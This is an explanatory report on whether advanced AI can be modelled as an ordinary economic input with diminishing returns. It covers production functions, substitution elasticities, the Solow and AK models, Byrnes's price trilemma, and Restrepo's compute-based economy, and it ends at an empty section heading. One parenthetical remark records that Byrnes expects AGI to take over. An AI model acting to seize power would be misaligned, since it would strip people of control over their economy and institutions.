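# Whether advanced AI can be modelled as a conventional economic input with diminishing returns

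## Inputs, production and the meanings of "diminishing returns"

An input, or factor of production, is anything used to make output, such as labour, machines, land or computing power. When a producer adds more of one input and keeps the others fixed, each addition usually raises output by less than the one before. For example, a tenth tractor adds less to a farm's output than the first did if the farm still has the same fields and the same two drivers. Economists call this diminishing returns. It is one of the oldest regularities in economics, and they expect it in nearly everything they study.

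Artificial intelligence supplies cognitive labour, the mental work of reasoning, writing, designing and deciding that only people used to do. People disagree about whether this labour has diminishing returns. If it does, AI is one useful input among others, and each addition of it will help less than the last. Many technologists think it does not, because the owner of a trained AI system can copy it at will and set it to work on research, including research into better AI.

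The published forecasts collected in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) have AI adding anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay by an economist who has worked on AI for two years, describes being caught between two sets of friends. The economists will find its ideas too obviously wrong to spend time on, and the AI people will find them too obviously right. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do.)

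The split does not follow professional lines so neatly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI experts to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the median economist forecast US growth of 3.5% a year for 2045 to 2049, and the median AI expert 5.3%. Both figures are far below 30%, and opinions differed more within each group than between them. Respondents also disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to an economy than about how fast AI would improve. Cunningham, by contrast, suspects that the sceptical growth models give modest numbers because their builders think AGI is decades away. If the survey is the better guide, much of the disagreement is about how inputs turn into output, which economists have long studied.

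### Production functions

A production function is a formula that takes quantities of inputs and returns a quantity of output. The textbook version has two inputs, capital $K$ (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour $L$:

$$Y = F(K, L)$$

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs fixed, or mathematically the derivative of $F$ with respect to that input. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models of AI, starts from the usual assumptions that more of either input raises output and that each extra unit adds less than the one before.

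Returns to scale are a different matter. They describe what happens when all the inputs rise in the same proportion. The usual assumption is constant returns to scale, under which doubling everything doubles output, and the intuition is that a firm could build an identical factory next door and staff it with identical workers. Nothing in this conflicts with a falling marginal product, as the most widely used production function shows. This is the Cobb-Douglas function:

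$$Y = A K^a L^{1-a}$$

Here $A$ is the general level of productivity and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, so $a$ is also capital's share of income, which is about a third in rich countries. With $a = 1/3$, doubling capital alone multiplies output by 1.26, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Increasing capital alone a hundredfold multiplies output by only 4.6 and reduces the marginal product of capital to about a twentieth of its initial value.

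Output can grow quickly despite diminishing returns, because an input can multiply faster than its marginal product falls. Cunningham's thought experiment uses a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour receives two thirds of income. It starts with 100 million AGIs, each equivalent to one worker, and doubles their number every year, so the effective US labour force also roughly doubles every year. Cunningham puts the resulting rise in GDP at a third a year, but the formula implies more. Even with capital fixed, doubling labour every year raises output by about 59% a year ($2^{2/3} \approx 1.59$), while the marginal product of labour falls by about a fifth a year.

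### The Solow model and total factor productivity

Why, then, do economists doubt that piling up an input can drive growth for long? The doubt goes back to a model from 1956, which students of growth still meet first. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, supposed that a society saves a constant fraction $s$ of its output and turns the savings into capital, while its labour force grows at a rate $n$ that has nothing to do with the economy. Writing $r$ for capital per worker, the model comes down to one equation for how $r$ changes over time:

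$$\dot r = s F(r, 1) - n r$$

The first term is the new capital that saving provides for each worker. The second is the capital needed to equip new workers to the same standard. As $r$ rises, the first term rises more and more slowly because the marginal product of capital falls, while the second rises in a straight line. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the two must cross. At the crossing point, capital per worker stops changing, and so does output per worker. An economy that starts above or below that point moves towards it.

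With productivity constant, output per worker settles at $(s/n)^{a/(1-a)}$, which for $a = 1/3$ is the square root of $s/n$. Doubling the saving rate therefore raises output per worker by about 41% in the long run, but output per worker stops growing once it reaches the new level.

Returns to capital diminish because the economy can make more capital out of its own output, but the supply of workers grows at a rate that does not depend on output. Solow stated the premise in a footnote, writing that "capital cannot be used to produce labor". The two camps are now largely arguing over that premise, since a data centre full of capable AI systems looks very much like capital that produces labour.

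In the standard account, lasting growth in output per head has to come from technology that makes workers more effective. If their effectiveness rises at a steady rate, capital accumulates to match and output per head grows at that rate. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek put the rate in developed countries at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

Statisticians track technology indirectly, through total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides an index of real output by an index of labour and capital combined (BLS 2026). In the American private business sector in 2025, output rose 2.6% and combined inputs rose 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Because TFP is a remainder, that 0.8% includes the effect of anything that shifts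 the relation between inputs and output, not only invention. Solow used "technical change" in 1957 as shorthand for any such shift, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called the remainder "a measure of our ignorance" (both quoted in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*).

### How easily one input replaces another

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes in advance how easily one input can replace another, a limitation that matters a good deal for AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this ease of replacement. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have σ = 0, because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ is exactly 1.

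To let σ take other values, economists use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For an input $X$ with weight $a$ and an input $Z$ with weight $1-a$, it is

$$Y = \left[a X^{\rho} + (1-a) Z^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Let $X$ be the work that AI does and $Z$ everything else that production needs. Suppose $Z$ is fixed at 1 and the two have equal weights, so $a = 1/2$. When $X$ is also 1, output is 1 for any value of σ. Now suppose $X$ increases a hundredfold.

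If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula simplifies to $Y = 2X/(X+1)$. Increasing X from 1 to 100 raises output from 1 to about 1.98. A further hundredfold increase raises it to about 1.9998, and no quantity of AI can take it past 2. If σ = 2, then ρ = 1/2 and the formula becomes $Y = \left((\sqrt{X}+1)/2\right)^2$. Increasing X from 1 to 100 now raises output from 1 to 30.25, and output has no upper limit.

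| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at X = 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| Output at X = 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Output at X = 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Marginal product of X at X = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal product of X at X = 100 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Marginal product of X as X grows without limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the lower rows, the marginal product of AI falls in every column, so an economist who says that AI has diminishing returns is right in all three worlds, including the one where output rises thirtyfold. The worlds differ in how far the marginal product falls. With σ = 0.5, it falls towards zero so quickly that the total gain in output never exceeds 1. With σ = 1, it also goes to zero, but slowly enough for output to grow without bound. With σ = 2, it never drops below a quarter.

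That floor of a quarter makes self-sustaining growth possible. Suppose the owners of the AI put 40% of output into more AI, one unit of output buys one unit of $X$, and nothing wears out. Once $X$ is large, each unit of it yields about a quarter of a unit of output a year, of which 40% is reinvested, so the stock grows at close to 10% a year indefinitely, even though $Z$ stays at 1. The third worked example in Solow's 1956 article is a function with σ = 2, and Solow noted that if saving is high enough, capital per worker and output per worker then rise for ever without any technical progress. The famous conclusion that capital alone cannot sustain growth therefore always depended on capital being a poor enough replacement for labour.

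Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as putting the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour today at no more than 1, which gives economists a fair reason to start from the left or middle column. This is weaker evidence about AI, because the estimates describe economies whose machines could not do most cognitive work, and whether AI will raise σ is in dispute. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement largely to how the two camps treat slow-growing inputs that output cannot do without. Economists take these inputs seriously, usually calling them bottlenecks or weak links, and AI optimists mostly don't.

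The equal weights in the example are also an assumption. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling on output is $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is AI's weight. Infinite AI raises output by 11% if that weight is a tenth, and to ten times its starting level if it is nine tenths. Two people can therefore agree that σ is 0.5 and still expect very different futures, if one thinks AI will take over a small part of the economy's work and the other thinks it will take over most of it. The ceiling also rises in proportion to $Z$. With equal weights, doubling everything that AI cannot supply raises the ceiling from 2 to 4.

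### Five claims that share a name

In this report, "diminishing returns" used alone means a falling marginal product. In debates about AI, people also use the phrase for at least four other claims. These are easy to confuse because they all imply that more of something will help less than one might hope.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| The marginal product of one input falls | A second computer on a desk helps its user less than the first one did |
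| Returns to scale are decreasing | A country doubles its machines and its workers on the same land, and gets less than twice the output |
| Ideas get harder to find | A field needs more researchers every decade to keep improving at the same rate |
| There is a ceiling on how much being smarter helps | No player, however brilliant, can force a win at noughts and crosses against a careful opponent |
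| Each gain in AI capability takes more compute (computing capacity) | Every further step up on a test takes ten times the compute of the step before |

Economists usually use "diminishing returns" to mean a falling marginal product, and computing is a good example. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, Jones adds, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Computing power grew while the supply of human judgement stayed roughly fixed, so the example doesn't show what would happen if judgement multiplied too.

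Decreasing returns to scale would be a stronger claim, because they would bind even if every input on the list grew together. In practice they appear when the list leaves something out. Solow assumed constant returns and said openly that this meant ignoring any scarce resource, such as land, that nobody can make more of. How much does the omission matter? Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources at under 5%. In a Cobb-Douglas function with a 5% share for resources, doubling all the other inputs multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2, which is a drag but a mild one. (If nothing can substitute for the scarce resource, so that σ is below 1, the drag eventually becomes a wall.)

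Returns to scale can be increasing even when the marginal product of capital falls, meaning that each additional machine adds less output than the last. A second factory can use the same chip design or drug formula as the first, at the same time. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling $K$ and $L$ while the designs stay the same doubles output, and doubling the productivity term $A$ as well quadruples it.

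The claim that ideas get harder to find concerns change over time, as discoveries already made leave harder ones behind. If it is true, progress slows when the number of researchers stays constant, but that number could grow. AI Frontiers points out that if AI systems can do research, the research workforce grows with compute instead of population, and growth accelerates if that workforce expands faster than the problems get harder. The marginal product of researchers can also fall when ideas are not getting harder to find. In a young field with many easy discoveries left, for example, a second laboratory may add little because it duplicates the work of the first.

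A ceiling on intelligence would limit how capable each AI worker could be, but not how many there could be. Cunningham considers two objections based on such a ceiling, the AI researcher François Chollet's view that people are already near the limits of intelligence and the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that IQ is only loosely correlated with wages. Cunningham replies that neither applies to the doubling workforce described earlier, because that experiment adds more workers without making any of them cleverer than a person. This reply is sound, but it would not help someone whose forecast depends on AI being far smarter than any human scientist. Even without a ceiling, there might be little growth if better and better designs all had to be tested on the same few test benches.

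The last input is compute. Trammell and Korinek note that the capabilities of large AI models improve with scale along fairly predictable curves, known as scaling laws. A common reading of these curves is that equal steps in performance require equal multiples of compute. Suppose each step requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Returns then diminish severely when measured in test scores per unit of compute. But a developer whose compute quadruples every year has ten times as much after about twenty months, so performance can keep improving at a steady rate for as long as that expansion lasts.

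Gains on a test also don't measure gains in economic output. If a tenfold increase in compute moves a system from drafting a contract that a lawyer must rewrite to producing one that a client can sign, the value of its work may rise much more than tenfold, which would increase the return on compute. The return can also fall. If a hundred times as much AI were available for the same total price, in an economy where σ is 0.5 and nothing else had grown, output would rise only from 1 to 1.98.

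## Whether AI counts as labour, capital or technology

AI could enter a standard production function as labour $L$, capital $K$ or the productivity term $A$, and the choice largely determines what the model predicts. If AI is treated as capital, its marginal product falls as it accumulates alongside a fixed number of workers. If AI is treated as labour, it is an input that Solow assumed could not be manufactured. If AI is treated as technology, every firm can use it at once, like a chip design.

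Official statisticians classify AI as capital. Experts on national accounts writing for the UN Statistics Division considered whether AI was a machine or software, using a self-driving car as their test case. They preferred to keep the term for software, because calling the whole car AI would imply that its main purpose is to reason rather than to carry people. IMF slides on the revised rules for national accounts list AI as a subcategory of computer software, which is a fixed asset like machinery. Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond (2026) explain in *AI and the rise of software investment* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics already captures AI implicitly in its productivity figures, through its measure of software capital.

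This bookkeeping is sensible, but it can count the same AI system partly as capital and partly as technology. Growth accountants credit an input with its share of income multiplied by its growth. If firms pay little for an AI system and gain a great deal from it, accountants count the small payment as capital's contribution and the rest of the gain as TFP.

### Ownership, copying, price and new work

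| | Labour | Capital | Technology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Each worker | Whoever bought it | The inventor for a while, then everyone | Developers own the models, others often own the chips |
| How more of it comes about | Births and schooling | Firms build it out of output | Someone discovers it once | Training happens once, but each running copy needs chips |
| What sets its price | What the work is worth | In the long run, the cost of making another | Patents and secrecy, since copying is almost free | In dispute |
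| Whether it finds new work for itself | Yes | No | No | A little now; AGI would |

AI looks like capital in how its ownership is distributed. Everyone has one brain and nobody can sell it, so income from thinking reaches most people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare Gini coefficients in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. These run from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The US coefficients they give are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect AI services to be even more concentrated, because few firms can afford to train a leading model.

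The last row supports the opposite view. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that economists have so far mostly treated AI as a tool that firms use in production, and they ask what changes once AI systems act in markets themselves. A system that could notice an unmet need and start a business to meet it would resemble an immigrant more than a machine such as a lathe, which does not look for customers.

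The remaining issue is the price, on which the categories give incompatible answers. Suppose a trained worker is good at most jobs and does work worth 100,000 dollars a year, and an employer can copy this worker, training included, for the price of the chips. If the chips cost 20,000 dollars, last four years and use 1,000 dollars of electricity a year, each copy costs 6,000 dollars a year. How many copies will employers make?

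Suppose first that buildings and machinery stay fixed. Employers keep adding copies until the marginal product of labour has fallen to 6,000 dollars. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where labour earns two thirds of income, the workforce has then grown to about 4,600 times its original size. Output has risen about 280-fold, and pay has fallen by 94% for both copies and people.

But firms can invest some of that output in more buildings and machinery. If these grow in step with the workforce, constant returns to scale keep the marginal product of labour at 100,000 dollars, while a copy still costs 6,000. Employers then never have a reason to stop adding copies. So an economist who thinks of the copies as a manufactured product will expect their price to fall to 6,000 dollars, and one who thinks of them as people will expect it to stay near 100,000.

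### Byrnes's trilemma

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, turned this clash into a trilemma about the price of AGI. By AGI, Byrnes means a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new trades.

One economic principle holds that labour keeps its value as the population grows. Wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do, and their work may even gain value, as it does in dense cities. Economists call the contrary belief, that the amount of work is fixed, the lump of labour fallacy. Applied to AGI, the principle implies that its labour will command a high price, because copies of it will keep finding valuable things to do. People would then keep well-paid work too, much as a good employee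 keeps a job when a better one moves to town.

Another principle is that higher demand for a manufactured good raises its price only temporarily. If demand for socks quadruples, socks become more expensive until somebody builds more sock factories. The price then falls, often below its original level because of larger scale and accumulated experience. This principle implies that AGI would have a low price. Based on how much computation a human brain does, Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under ten cents an hour, and people who had to compete with that could not earn enough to eat.

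Plenty of historical evidence supports both principles. Byrnes keeps both by dropping the assumption that the price of AGI labour settles. When the price is high, manufacturers profit by making more AGI, which shifts the supply curve to the right. When it is low, entrepreneurial AGIs profit by finding new uses for cheap AGI labour, which shifts the demand curve to the right. The price at any time depends on which curve is moving faster, but quantities keep growing either way until solar cells and factories cover the planet. Byrnes concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100% a year.

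That breaks a third principle, equally well supported, which is that economies do not grow like that. Byrnes would drop this one, on the assumption that markets and the rule of law survive and that AGI does not take over. (Byrnes in fact expects a takeover, and regards the whole exercise as somewhat moot.)

The argument for growth without a resting point seems right to me given its premises, but the figure of 100% also depends on equipment becoming much cheaper. In the copying example, output per worker is 150,000 dollars. Suppose each worker, human or copy, needs buildings and machinery worth three years of that output, or 450,000 dollars. An equipped copy then costs 470,000 dollars and produces 150,000 a year. Even if nobody consumed anything and nothing wore out, the economy would grow by about 32% a year. For growth to pass 100%, the equipment would have to become more than two thirds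 cheaper. So Byrnes needs the manufacturing principle to work on factories, power stations and robots as well as chips.

Byrnes later cited cyanobacteria as a precedent. These microbes are in effect tiny factories that build copies of themselves from common materials and sunlight, some within a day. They show that fast physical replication is possible, but not when engineers could match it.

### Replies to the trilemma

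One reader of Byrnes's post asked in what units the price was supposed to be high or low. A chip's price can be high relative to the value of the work it does and low relative to the whole economy. If the economy grows a hundredfold while an AI copy still produces 100,000 dollars a year, the copy's pay stays the same in dollars but falls by 99% as a share of the economy. Another reader added that wages could collapse when measured in computing power while most manufactured goods became cheaper even faster, which would leave people better off than now.

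These replies remove the contradiction between the words "high" and "low", but they leave the gap between what a copy earns and what it costs, since both are in dollars. That gap drives the expansion. Byrnes relied on it in the discussion, arguing that the value of producing more AGI would stay far above the cost.

A different objection was that there is no single market for AI labour. Supply may exceed demand in translation but fall short of it in plumbing, and workers can move between the two, so averages mislead. American average hourly earnings jumped during the Covid pandemic, for instance, largely because so many low-paid jobs had stopped. This is a good reason not to infer human wages from the price of AGI, but a weaker objection to the growth argument, which requires only that copying be profitable in enough markets. Another reader pointed out that, as with most technology, the newest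 AI is expensive and two-year-old AI is cheap.

In the exchange most relevant to diminishing returns, Byrnes wrote that if a trillion hammers appeared in a town, people would have to dispose of them, whereas AGIs would keep inventing things to do. Byrnes thinks most economists class AGI as "capital", like hammers, and so assume that the world needs only a limited amount of it. In production-function terms, hammers are useless without workers, and the number of workers is fixed. An AGI with robots supplies its own labour, though it still needs land, energy and materials.

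In August 2025 Byrnes made the complaint more harshly, arguing that an education in economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. In Byrnes's view, students learn to see AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, and stop asking what its motives are or who will hold power. They also learn to expect markets to reach equilibrium and to use GDP to measure how much the world has changed. Byrnes considers GDP a poor measure of this because a cheap new technology may barely change it if other sectors stay expensive.

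Defenders of economics replied that a market is in equilibrium whenever buyers and sellers agree on today's price, and that growth models often include equilibria that change over time. They also pointed to human capital, a concept for skills that fit neither labour nor capital in the traditional sense. One commenter thought the disagreement was really about what AGI will be able to do. Another attributed it to doubts that superintelligence is plausible within the next decade or so, and called those doubts the mainstream position across academia.

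In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast modest growth even when asked to assume very capable AI, so doubt about the technology cannot fully explain their forecasts. Training in economics may not fully explain low forecasts either, because the AI experts' median forecast was also far below anything Byrnes expects, and not all of those experts had studied economics.

### Cowen's mixture

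Tyler Cowen, one of the economists whom Byrnes criticised, describes AI in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) as partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in total factor productivity. He compares it to a piece of Star Trek technology that has fallen into the back garden, and asks how long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do. He thinks neither the Solow model nor Paul Romer's model of growth through ideas gives a reliable answer to that question.

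Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects it to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because other inputs do not keep pace. In an interview with *The Economist*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he listed energy, regulation, data and human stupidity among these inputs, and said that their weaknesses limit growth more as AI gets stronger.

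The post *Dare I call this the Lump of Intelligence fallacy* accuses Cowen of assuming a fixed demand for intelligence. The accusation is mistaken, because Cowen's argument needs only an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 between intelligence and everything else. Extra intelligence can then always be worth something while the total gain stays modest. The post also reports that when someone asked Cowen whether a large rise in population would drive growth, he replied that this was too much of a one-factor model and that populations have often grown without much innovation. This reply challenges Byrnes's labour principle, because the evidence for that principle comes from places where capital and institutions grew along with the population. But if the standard models are unreliable for AI, they cannot support Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point either, and he calls that figure very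 much a guess.

### Hardware and software

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, agreed with Byrnes that the old categories mislead, and had already proposed others. He first set them out in *The Hardware–Software Model* (2019), and Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka give the fullest account in *Hardware and software* (2024). They argue that all production is physical action that follows instructions. Hardware, which includes muscles and machines, performs the action, and software, which includes human thought and computer programs, provides the instructions. Growiec's summary, *The Hardware-Software Framework*, distinguishes inputs by whether they supply energy or information, not by whether they are human.

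Within each category people and machines can replace each other, but hardware and software are complements, because instructions are useless if nothing carries them out. The production function is

$$Y = F\big(\zeta N + K,\; A(hN + \psi\chi K)\big)$$

The first argument is hardware, which is the physical labour of $N$ workers, who each supply $\zeta$, plus machines $K$. The second is software, which depends on the stock of technological knowledge $A$, the average worker's skill $h$, the share of machines that are computers $\chi$, and the quality of the algorithms $\psi$. Programs cost almost nothing to copy, so digital software expands to use all available compute.

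The important feature is that $K$ appears twice. Suppose the weights are equal, σ = 0.5, muscle power is ignored and knowledge is fixed. If only people can think, the supply of software stays at 1 and output can never pass the old ceiling of 2. If each unit of $K$ also supplies as much cognitive work as the whole population, raising $K$ from 1 to 100 raises output from 1.33 to about 100, and the marginal product of $K$ never falls below 1. Hardware and software are still as hard to substitute for each other as before, and each still has diminishing returns on its own. Capital avoids diminishing returns because adding more of it now increases both.

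This works only if software can do every essential cognitive task. Growiec and colleagues describe a task with two steps, one that a program can do and one that only a person can do. However good the program becomes, the program and the person remain complements, and the person limits the result. In analysing American data from 1968 to 2019, they therefore assume that human and digital thinking were complements. They find that software as a whole grew faster than hardware, and that human skills contributed most to growth, followed by digital software. They expect growth to rise by an order of magnitude if AI can do every cognitive task, but they also assume that energy, raw materials and data never run short, which excludes several items on Cowen's list.

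Their distinction between mechanisation (machines replacing muscle) and automation (programs replacing thought) also weakens the historical case for Byrnes's labour principle. When machines took over physical work in the Industrial Revolution, people moved into jobs that needed thinking. That is weak evidence of where people will go when programs take over the thinking.

### Whether a better computer augments capital or labour

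A faster computer can be seen as making labour more effective, because it lets an accountant finish more accounts in a day, or as making capital more effective, because it is a better machine. In a Cobb-Douglas function the two descriptions are interchangeable. If capital's share is a third, doubling the effectiveness of capital raises output by as much as making labour 41% more effective.

The choice matters when σ differs from 1. If σ is below 1, making capital more effective lowers capital's share of income and raises labour's, so a model that treats automation as more effective capital predicts that robots will increase labour's share. Acemoglu and Restrepo pointed to unappealing implications of this general approach in *Modeling Automation* (2018). Growiec and colleagues avoid the problem through their definitions. They argue that physical work can vary only in amount, not in quality,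 so they count a faster computer as more capital and a better program as better software.

Task-based models, in which output comes from many tasks that people or machines perform, start from the observation that hardly any technology improves an input at everything. In an example from Acemoglu (2023), *Economic Growth Lecture 10*, a drill makes a worker much better at drilling holes and no better at anything else. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026), in *Tasks at work*, distinguish technologies that help people with tasks they already do, technologies that do the same for machines, automation (which moves tasks from people to machines), and the creation of new tasks. The same computer can do all four by helping an accountant check an invoice, adding up columns faster than the last model did, drafting the tax return that the accountant used to draft, and creating the job of auditing its drafts.

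The differences matter for pay. Suppose production consists of ten equally important tasks with σ = 1 between them, and machines do three, so workers earn 70% of income. If machines become twice as good at their three tasks, output and wages both rise by 23%. If machines instead take over a fourth task, the workers' share drops to 60%. Wages then fall by more than a tenth if the machines are barely cheaper than the people they replace, because output hardly rises. If the machines are far cheaper, output can grow enough to raise wages despite the smaller share.

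Automation also makes a task improve faster afterwards, because it replaces slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider this the main benefit of automation. If automation continues until no task needs a person, the remaining input is compute, and Restrepo models AGI on that basis.

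## What happens when machines can replace labour entirely

In Solow's model, returns to capital diminish because machines pile up around a labour force that nobody can manufacture. Now suppose that capital can do the workers' jobs as well. Society can put a fraction $u$ of its capital to work as machinery and the rest to work as labour. With constant returns to scale, output becomes

$$Y = F\big(uK,\,(1-u)K\big) = K\,F(u,\,1-u) = AK$$

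Here $A$ is the output of one unit of capital split optimally between machinery and labour, and no longer the general level of productivity. Doubling $K$ doubles both machinery and labour, so output doubles, and the marginal product of capital stays at $A$ however much capital there is. Economists call this the AK case. It is the strongest argument in growth theory against diminishing returns, because its only addition to the textbook model is the assumption that capital can do all the work.

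If people invest a fraction $s$ of output and a fraction $\delta$ of capital wears out each year, output grows at the constant rate $sA - \delta$, even if nobody invents anything. Trammell and Korinek distinguish between a permanently higher growth rate, a growth rate that rises without limit, and infinite output in finite time. The AK case by itself gives at most the first of these.

Growth does not have to be fast either. The copied worker in the previous section produces 150,000 dollars a year with 20,000 dollars of chips and 450,000 dollars of buildings and machinery. Suppose every copy needs as much equipment as a person does, society invests a quarter of its output, and a quarter of the chips and 5% of the buildings and machinery wear out each year. The economy then grows by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as rich countries grow now.

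The result is very different if the inputs combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour earns two thirds of income. It then pays to give each copy only about 10,000 dollars' worth of equipment and use many copies to get more output from each machine. A dollar of capital yields about 1.40 dollars a year instead of 32 cents, and the economy grows by about 16% a year, even though most of its capital is now chips that wear out quickly. Both economies have escaped diminishing returns to capital, but they differ in how far cheap AI labour can reduce the need for expensive equipment.

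In an automation model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, draws a firmer conclusion. It finds that growth models often predict explosive growth by default once AI can replace people on most or all tasks, and that with realistic parameters this holds under constant as well as increasing returns to scale. "Explosive" in this literature often just means very fast. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, for example, Besiroglu discussed sustained growth at ten or more times the usual rates in rich economies.

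The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result depends on an exact condition. If output rises with capital to a power even slightly below 1, diminishing returns come back and growth eventually settles down. That is true, but it can take a long time. With the 5% share for natural resources used earlier, capital could grow a thousandfold and each unit would still produce 71% of what it did at the start.

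### Restrepo's economy of people and compute

The AK case has nothing to say about people, who would still be there. The economist Pascual Restrepo brings them back in. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides production into many types of work, indexed by $\omega$. People supply $L(\omega)$ hours of each type, and computers can supply it too, at a cost of $\alpha(\omega)$ units of compute for every hour of human work replaced. The amount of work done is therefore

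$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $Q(\omega)$ is the compute assigned to it. Output depends on all the $X(\omega)$ together, with constant returns to scale.

Restrepo adds two premises. The first is AGI, meaning that $\alpha(\omega)$ is finite for every type of work, so enough compute can replace any worker. The second is that total compute $Q$ grows without limit. For physical work, Restrepo lets $Q$ stand for a bundle of compute and energy that also drives machines. For work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, he argues that enough compute can compensate for its absence, because few people would insist on a human therapist if a team of superhuman ones were always available.

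A type of work is a *bottleneck* if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work also grows or its marginal product rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples.

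Could people keep one bottleneck to themselves? As compute multiplied all the other work, the value of an hour in that bottleneck would climb until it exceeded the cost of $\alpha(\omega)$ units of compute, and somebody would automate it. Compute therefore ends up in every bottleneck. (Some supplementary work may stay human, because it never becomes valuable enough to be worth the compute.)

From then on, an hour of human work is worth exactly the compute it saves. A person who does an hour of type $\omega$ frees $\alpha(\omega)$ units of compute for use elsewhere, so people do best in the work that computers find most expensive. Let $c_s$ be the compute saved by someone with skill $s$ in that work, and $H_s$ the number of people with the skill. The economy behaves as if it had a single input, made up of real compute plus the compute that people save. If all work is a bottleneck, constant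 returns to scale then give

$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\Big)$$

The constant $A$ is the output of one unit of compute. Human work that stays supplementary adds a bounded term, so it does not affect long-run growth. Wages stop rising and equal $A c_s$. Since $Q$ keeps growing and the human term does not, labour's share of income tends to zero.

In a small example economy, output is $\sqrt{X_1 X_2}$, where $X_1$ is planning and $X_2$ is building. The economy has 100 people, who can each do either job. Replacing one person takes 1 unit of compute in planning and 4 in building.

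| Compute | Output | Marginal product of compute | Wage | Labour's share | Output if only people can build | Wage if only people can build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% | 200 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 0.25 | 1 | 9% | 632 | 3.2 |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 0.25 | 1 | 1% | 2,000 | 10 |

Between 100 and 400 units, compute has diminishing returns because computers do all the planning and people do all the building. At 400 units, it becomes worthwhile to use computers for building too, and the marginal product of compute stops falling. It stays at 0.25 however much compute is added. Wages in this economy are twice what they were without computers. They would be far higher if computers could never build, though total output would be much lower.

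Restrepo proves that the sum of wages can never fall below its level before AGI, provided compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In the proof, a group of workers can move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a market economy, they would already have moved if they could earn more there, so they must earn at least as much outside. The result covers only total wages, so particular workers can lose, and it compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. If the software for building arrives late in the example, when there are already 40,000 units of compute, wages fall overnight from 10 to 1, which is still above the original 0.5. Restrepo expects this kind of sudden change if automation is limited by software, and a gradual adjustment if it is limited by compute.

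In Restrepo's model, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, but still at a steady rate. There is no singularity, which Restrepo says would require "an exploding amount of compute". But the model takes the growth of compute as given, whereas in reality people use output to build chips and data centres. If output were used to build compute while AI research also made each unit of compute more productive, each round of investment would be proportionately larger than the last, and the same equations would produce explosive growth. So the model shows that AGI can end diminishing returns to compute without causing a singularity, but leaves open whether it would cause one.

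### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital

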